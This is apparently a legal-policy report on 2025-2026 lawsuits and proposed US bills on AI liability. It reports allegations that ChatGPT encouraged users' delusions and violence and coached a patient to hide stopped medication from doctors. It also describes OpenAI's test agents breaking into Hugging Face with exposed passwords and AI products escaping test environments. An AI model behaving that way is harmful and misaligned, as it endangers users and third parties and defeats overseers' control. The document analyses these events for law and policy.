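Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal suit, claiming that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him.

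OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's, which is now among the coordinated cases. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg decided only that both suits could continue, but he treated harm to a third person as a separate causal question.

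The Florida cases concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded at least five. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with the killings, and he pleaded not guilty. Court records show that he had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024. In the two hours before the attack, he asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when the student union was busiest, according to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026).

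Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry in April 2026 and said his office would bring murder charges against a person who had given the same answers as ChatGPT. On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had aided violence, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) reports that the counts include negligence, product liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. Florida seeks penalties and court orders, so the state could win without the victims receiving anything.

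In September a federal judge returned Florida's suit to the state courts (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis (2026), *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). No outcome was public by early December. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general an express power to seek court orders before a catastrophe, whereas Florida has to rely on general law for a much more drastic order.

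In the deadliest case, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then died by suicide. Seven suits in the federal court in San Francisco allege that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". According to the complaints, safety staff urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders only deactivated the account. She opened another and resumed the conversations.

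In a suit filed in November 2026, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and drew up a plan for her to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case in April because they thought the evidence was insufficient. To hold OpenAI responsible, Gates will first have to prove that she planned a crime, although the standard of proof is lower in a civil court.

### Whether the user's crime breaks the chain

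OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suits by victims of the university shooting. It first argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Conway took a different view of Character.AI. After the claimants amended their complaints, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The court had published no ruling on these motions by early December.

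The argument about a duty to warn depends on whether the claimants blame OpenAI for something it did or for failing to step in. American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Users confide in chatbots too, but a therapist has few patients and is professionally trained to judge them, so applying the rule to a software company would extend it considerably.

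A defendant that creates a danger owes reasonable care even without such a relationship. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener who reached a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The same court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving, and it rejected the station's free-speech defence.

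The claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, which would make the harm OpenAI's own doing. OpenAI replies that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" and gave only widely available facts.

If a duty exists, the next issue is causation. Under California's standard jury instruction on third parties' crimes, the defendant must prove that it neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to use the situation it created to commit "this type of act". OpenAI could therefore be liable without having foreseen a particular killer or town. It has considered this type of act in its own rules. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes OpenAI's policy of training models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and of telling the police about an imminent and credible risk to others.

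In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general also warned 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, that developers could be held accountable when their products encourage crimes. The warning helps the Canadian families because it came two months before their relatives died, but it doesn't help the victims in Florida, who were shot in April 2025.

OpenAI's point about public information is that Ikner could have found the same answers without ChatGPT. He could have learned when a student union is busy by standing outside it, and a search engine would have answered most simple questions. The argument works less well against the complaint by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, because she objects that ChatGPT received all the gunman's questions and never put them together. According to the Hindustan Times, she alleges that ChatGPT told him what would draw national attention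 to a shooting, and that it either "failed to connect the dots" because of a defect or had a design that could never have recognised the threat. She also has to defeat OpenAI's First Amendment defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on her filing disputing it.

### What the company's monitoring proves

If their account is true, the Tumbler Ridge families have the strongest evidence of foreseeability, because OpenAI's staff had identified one dangerous person and discussed calling the police. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not reported the account. OpenAI has since widened its criteria for referrals and says it would report the same account today. Under the federal rules of evidence, claimants normally cannot use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, but they can use it to show that the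 improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

The families must also prove causation. Eight months passed between the alert and the killings, and they must show that a report would probably have led the police to do something effective. OpenAI could also argue that an alert is a poor predictor of violence. It claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, a figure the claimants' lawyers cited in the coordinated cases. If one user in a million triggered a false alarm each week, OpenAI would report more than 700 innocent people to the police every week. A jury would have to decide whether human review could have separated this account from the rest, and the allegation that staff asked for a referral suggests that it did.

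If alerts count against a company, it has a reason to monitor less, much as the fear of lawsuits can discourage testing. Joshi's either-or allegation would reduce that incentive, because a developer would be liable for ignoring a threat it detected and could be liable for building a system unable to detect one. The second claim is harder to win, because the claimants have to show what better monitoring would have found. Neither claim works well against a company that publishes its model's weights and never sees users' conversations.

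### The suits of autumn 2026

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated their suits, using the same lawyers and long identical passages, but filed separately, so judges in eight states could reach different conclusions about the same product. Many of the accusations repeat those the states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

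Two days later, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, announced a suit in San Francisco. Twenty-three days before he died by suicide in April 2026, he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and the family complains that nobody warned them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). The Habibs say that he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI could not easily repeat its argument from *Raine* about earlier risk factors. He also died two months after the company retired GPT-4o, which makes it harder to blame that model.

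Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her prescribed medication, which no doctor had approved, and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI responded that the model had been discontinued. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also affect people who take their medication. Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* points out that no court has established that stopping the medication killed her.

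The parents' lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Users cannot override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice carries less weight, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed. The Raines made the same comparison with copyright, but the Wans can cite a public document. OpenAI's best answer is that the medical rule is harder to apply, since a model that refused to discuss medicines at all would fail many people with ordinary questions about their prescriptions.

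### From one victim to sixty

An appeal in the coordinated cases could lead to a published decision that a chatbot is a product, or that its developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom a user may attack. That decision would bind trial judges throughout California, so the families could rely on it if the extortionists attacked a hospital and a power network there. A trial court's ruling in Florida would be persuasive but not binding.

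The families would have a better case on foreseeability than Joshi. The developer's own tests had revealed the danger, so it could hardly prove that it had no reason to expect this type of crime. The safeguards it added are further evidence that it foresaw the danger, as OpenAI's usage policies are in *Raine*. The defence that the information was public would also be weaker, since expert help with an attack on a power network is harder to find than a building's opening hours. If the developer's monitoring had also flagged the gang's account, the families could add a claim like the one from Tumbler Ridge.

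Causation would be simpler in one respect than in the coordinated cases, where the users had different histories and conversations. The families in the scenario would share one set of logs and one attack, so a single trial could decide for all 60 whether the developer's carelessness caused the deaths. But they would still have to answer the argument that the gang could have used a rival's model, which matters less in suits about a chatbot's long relationship with one user.

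A win for the Raines would do little to establish how much a developer must spend to prevent a rare disaster. The jury would judge safeguards against a danger that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged hundreds of times in one boy's messages, whereas the Hand formula is much harder to apply to an event that has never happened. A verdict for one death would also not test what happens when damages exceed a developer's assets. The lawsuits include no claim by a power company for damaged equipment or lost income.

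The criminals' share of the blame could reduce what the families receive. In a California negligence suit, a defendant pays for non-economic harm, such as the loss of a parent's company, only in proportion to its share of the fault, although it can owe all of the economic loss. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked outside a bar sued its owner. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar, which therefore paid 20% of the non-economic damages. If each of the 60 families suffered $5 million of non-economic harm, a developer with a 20% share would owe $60 million of the $300 million total, and the families would have to collect most of the rest from the extortionists.

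## Federal liability bills in the US Congress, 2025–2026

A federal statute could settle nationwide the questions that judges in Florida and California are deciding case by case, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Members of both parties had written bills on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Other proposals would stop states from making some of their own rules for AI developers.

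### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the text in the Congressional Record (2025), the bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law, so judges would no longer have to decide whether they are products, as Conway had to. The bill has no threshold of computing power or cost, and its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes or assists with predictions, recommendations or decisions, including a small company's credit-scoring tool.

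A claimant could hold a developer liable on any of four grounds:

1. The developer designed the system carelessly.
2. It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express warranty.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

On every ground, the claimant must show that the failing was a proximate cause of the harm. The first two grounds are forms of negligence. The third is close to the scientists' proposal on false safety claims, because the bill defines an express warranty to include any material, positive statement about the product. A developer that described its model as unable to help attack power networks might have given such a warranty. The fourth is strict liability, which the bill extends to people who never bought the product.

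The bill also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, so a developer could not argue that an ability nobody had programmed was not part of the design. Bengio and colleagues took much the same position in *Science*.

For design claims, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". The requirement is carelessly drafted, as it refers to claims under the first ground, negligent design, but describes them as claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of the fourth ground, strict liability. A claimant could therefore argue that a strict liability claim needs no proof of an alternative design. This argument could decide cases, since victims may struggle to show how a developer could have built a frontier model differently.

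Two rules would make a defect easier to prove. A product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, although compliance would not rule out a defect. A jury could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one, but this inference would help little after an unprecedented disaster.

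The bill treats anyone who uses or operates an AI system as a deployer, including private individuals. Deployers become liable as developers if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, deployers may also be liable for everything it would have owed. This partly addresses the judgment-proof problem, but it is harsh on deployers. If a start-up went bankrupt, a clinic that had used its AI assistant might have to compensate patients for a defect it could not have found, and could recover almost nothing from the start-up. The rule would at least give customers a reason to prefer developers with assets or insurance.

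The bill would let individuals (alone or in class actions), state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court for damages and court orders. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties. The bill sets no amount for these penalties and no cap on damages. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and companies could not use contracts to waive claimants' rights. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, raises fairness and due process concerns about this.

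*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley and Durbin expected the bill to make companies design safe systems instead of rushing them to market, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. Most of the bill's rules resemble those already governing makers of physical goods, so Reason's objection is strongest against the breadth of the definition, which would impose strict liability on the makers of quite ordinary software.

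### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft bill called the Trump America AI Act. Its liability rules closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, and a deployer that modified or misused a system would be liable as if it were the developer.

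Blackburn added a duty of care for chatbots, which the draft treats under unfair or deceptive trade practices. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after the law took effect. The repeal would probably affect frontier developers less than social networks, because it is already doubtful that Section 230 protects companies that generate their own text.

The draft was meant to create a single set of national rules and would preempt certain state AI laws. But it would let states adopt stronger protections, and Barnes & Thornburg advised its clients to keep their state compliance programmes.

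### Break-ins by developers' own agents

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities, which included using exposed passwords and getting into internal systems. OpenAI had built and run the agents itself, with no customer or criminal directing them, and the organisations they entered had no part in the experiment.

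Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, then sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is fighting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Those steps are weak evidence of whether it had contained its agents properly beforehand. Florida's attorney general has also raised the subject in his existing case against the company. According to Dickinson Wright, his complaint alleges that by late September developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI products had evaded safety limits, escaped test environments or misbehaved in similar ways.

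Hacking law fits these events badly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows anyone who loses at least $5,000 to sue, but it generally applies only if somebody intentionally accessed a computer. Software has no intent in law, and a company may not know what its agents are doing.

Negligence does not depend on intent. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a panel in Washington that the law would look at the company's conduct: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, *Panel*). A victim could argue that OpenAI isolated or monitored its agents poorly, or reacted too slowly. But if the victim's only loss was the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its effects, the rule against claims for purely economic loss might bar the claim.

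The AI LEAD Act would have been of little use. Its design standard applies at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved. The bill also lists individuals, but not companies, among those who may sue.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the break-ins on 30 September. He said that a company whose product crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank should be responsible if it had made the product recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. President Donald Trump and several technology companies had just agreed on voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal considered the commitments unenforceable because a company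 could stop being morally bound.

The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. As MeriTalk describes it, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop either.

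Hawley spoke of reckless design, but the bill's "reason to know" standard for developers seems closer to negligence, which makes the bill stronger for victims. A developer could not protect itself by avoiding tests, and after the summer's break-ins few frontier developers could plausibly deny having reason to know. But this is a low standard for a crime. Murphy said that heads of AI companies should face prison for the damage their products do, while speakers at the Washington panel cautioned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent had done something unlawful.

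The civil part of the new bill faces an obstacle because the hacking statute currently bars private suits over negligent software design. The bill would have to override that exclusion for victims to benefit from its standard for developers.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would clarify when developers are liable for harm that their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley-Murphy bill as a proposal for new legal claims over hacking by AI agents. Also on 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch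 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The framework would require developers to report serious incidents, such as losing control of an agent.

The Senate's Republican majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a different kind of bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their September draft would have placed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, companies could challenge its decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws.

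A federal duty of care could help or hurt victims. If Congress left state tort claims alone, a victim's family could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence. If the bill displaced state claims and only the government could enforce the duty, the family could not collect anything for a breach, even though the duty was well defined.

| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who could sue | Remedies |
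|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a defective product | Individuals, classes, state attorneys general, US attorney general | Damages and court orders; civil penalties for the US attorney general |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, broken warranty or strict liability | People harmed by an AI system | Damages |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers: no reasonable safeguards despite reason to know of the danger. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | US and state attorneys general; victims through the hacking statute | Court orders, damages, criminal punishment |
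| CLAIM Act draft | Would clarify developers' liability for their agents | Third parties harmed by AI agents | Damages |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Enforcement by the federal government | Power to block a model's release |

Some proposals written in response to the Hugging Face break-in might not have applied to it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed what had happened. The bill would require developers of the largest systems to be able to shut them down. They could owe the government penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries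 an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out. The break-in began during an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

### The AI LEAD Act applied to the test scenario

If the AI LEAD Act had been in force when the extortionists attacked the hospital and the power network, the families could have sued the developer in federal court for both negligence and strict liability. The bill's strict liability provision expressly covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the attack was foreseeable because the developer's tests had revealed the danger. This wording favours the families more than the EU directive's recital, which describes foreseeable use as lawful behaviour.

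The families would still have to show that the model was defective. The bill does not define a defect for strict liability, so a court would probably apply existing tests and ask whether stronger safeguards were available. The families would also have to answer the argument that the gang could have used a rival's model, and the bill contains no presumption of causality to help them.

The gang's share of the blame could greatly reduce what the developer owes. Because the gang intentionally misused the model, the bill would make it liable as a developer too. The sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explains that a developer and a deployer may be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm, which ordinarily allows a victim to collect the full amount from either.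 But the text of the bill adds that each is liable in this way "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which could be read as limiting each to its own share. Suppose again that the 60 families suffered $300 million of non-economic harm and a jury put 20% of the fault on the developer. The developer could owe all $300 million on the summary's reading, but only $60 million on the narrower one.

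It is even less clear whether the hospital and the power company could sue under the bill. The bill counts financial loss and damaged property as harm, its findings mention businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. But the provision that creates the right to sue names only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, it would leave both companies to rely on state tort law. The rule on insolvent developers would not help anyone here, because the gang was the only deployer. If the gang had reached the model through another company's application, that company might have had to pay in the developer's place.

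### The AI Agent Accountability Act applied to the test scenario

The Hawley-Murphy bill would be easier to use against this developer in one way, because the developer knew what its model could do. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence suit. But the bill would apply only if the model had acted as an agent, so it probably would not cover the developer if the extortionists had asked the model for advice and carried out the attack by hand.

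If the model did run the attack, and the bill gave victims the same civil claim that hacking law gives them now, the hospital and the power company would fare better than under any other law applied to the scenario so far. The hacking statute lets a victim recover the cost of responding to an attack and restoring its systems. It also covers revenue lost because service was interrupted, which negligence law often excludes.

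The families would have more trouble suing under the statute. It allows civil suits by those who suffer "damage or loss", and it defines both words in terms of computer systems and the costs of an attack. Physical injury is one of the circumstances that can permit a suit, so a judge might allow the families' claims, but the statute is poorly suited to wrongful death. They would have a better chance under the AI LEAD Act or state law.

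Prosecutors could also charge the developer, but they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its safeguards were unreasonable. That would be difficult if the developer had discovered the danger and tried to block it. A conviction might punish the developer severely without compensating the victims.

### Proposals to override state law

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to replace differing state AI rules with a light national framework. The order directed the secretary of commerce to identify state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also sought to withhold some federal funding from states that kept such laws. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* called it unclear whether the administration could preempt state law in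 this way. Lieu's office said that "only Congress" could do so.

The order poses little direct threat to the families in the scenario because it targets laws about AI, such as the disclosure acts in California and New York, whereas a negligence suit rests on law that applies to everybody. If the administration got those acts struck down, victims would lose documents that might have helped them prove fault.

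In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced some state rules for three years. Trahan's office presented it as a way to make the best state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national standards, with civil penalties and injunctions for developers that broke them (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). The law firm McGuireWoods reads the preemption clause as leaving common-law claims intact, so victims could still have sued for negligence.

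The two representatives then introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

Such a clause may also block lawsuits, depending on its wording, because US courts often treat a jury's verdict as a rule imposed by the state. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims against its maker, because damages under state law would have added a "requirement" to the federal ones. A developer could similarly argue that damages impose "obligations". The families' main argument, that the safeguards were too weak, would fall outside the three subjects in the FRONTIER Act, but an argument that the developer should have hired outside testers or warned the authorities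 sooner might be covered.

A clause expressly preserving victims' claims would remove most but not all of this risk. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car without an airbag even though the federal safety act preserved common-law liability. The suit conflicted with a regulation that deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. The Senate negotiators' draft could raise the same problem. If the government had reviewed a model and allowed its release, the developer would argue that a jury could not call the release careless.

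Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill of its own, which would also displace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to publish safety plans, test models and undergo regular outside reviews. The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

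The subjects on which the draft would preempt state law do not include compensation for victims. The draft would again overlap with tort law in claims about missing audits and late reports.

The strongest criticism of these proposals is that they would override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance as written. A commission of House Democrats said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu accepts that federal rules can displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but would reject a bill that treated the federal standard as a ceiling.

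Trahan moved towards the critics on 19 November, when she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would displace only weaker state laws, creating what the outline calls a "federal floor". The AI LEAD Act took that approach from the start. It would displace only state law that conflicts with it and would allow stronger protections, so it would add a federal claim without removing the state ones.

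### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The AI LEAD Act had made little progress by June 2026, when the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill listed four cosponsors and no action since its introduction.

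The new majorities are not large enough to pass a liability law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Hawley is an obvious candidate, and Blackburn's draft suggests that he is not the only Republican who supports liability. But Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which would be 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

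Democrats also have other priorities for AI, including data centres and the oversight of chip exports. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier AI safety but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trahan may go ahead with her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for AI liability rules and compulsory incident reports.

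Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House. According to Crowell & Moring, his agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them. Those measures are closer to the disclosure and audit laws that states adopted after the veto of SB 1047 than to the bill itself, which would have let the attorney general sue for damages.
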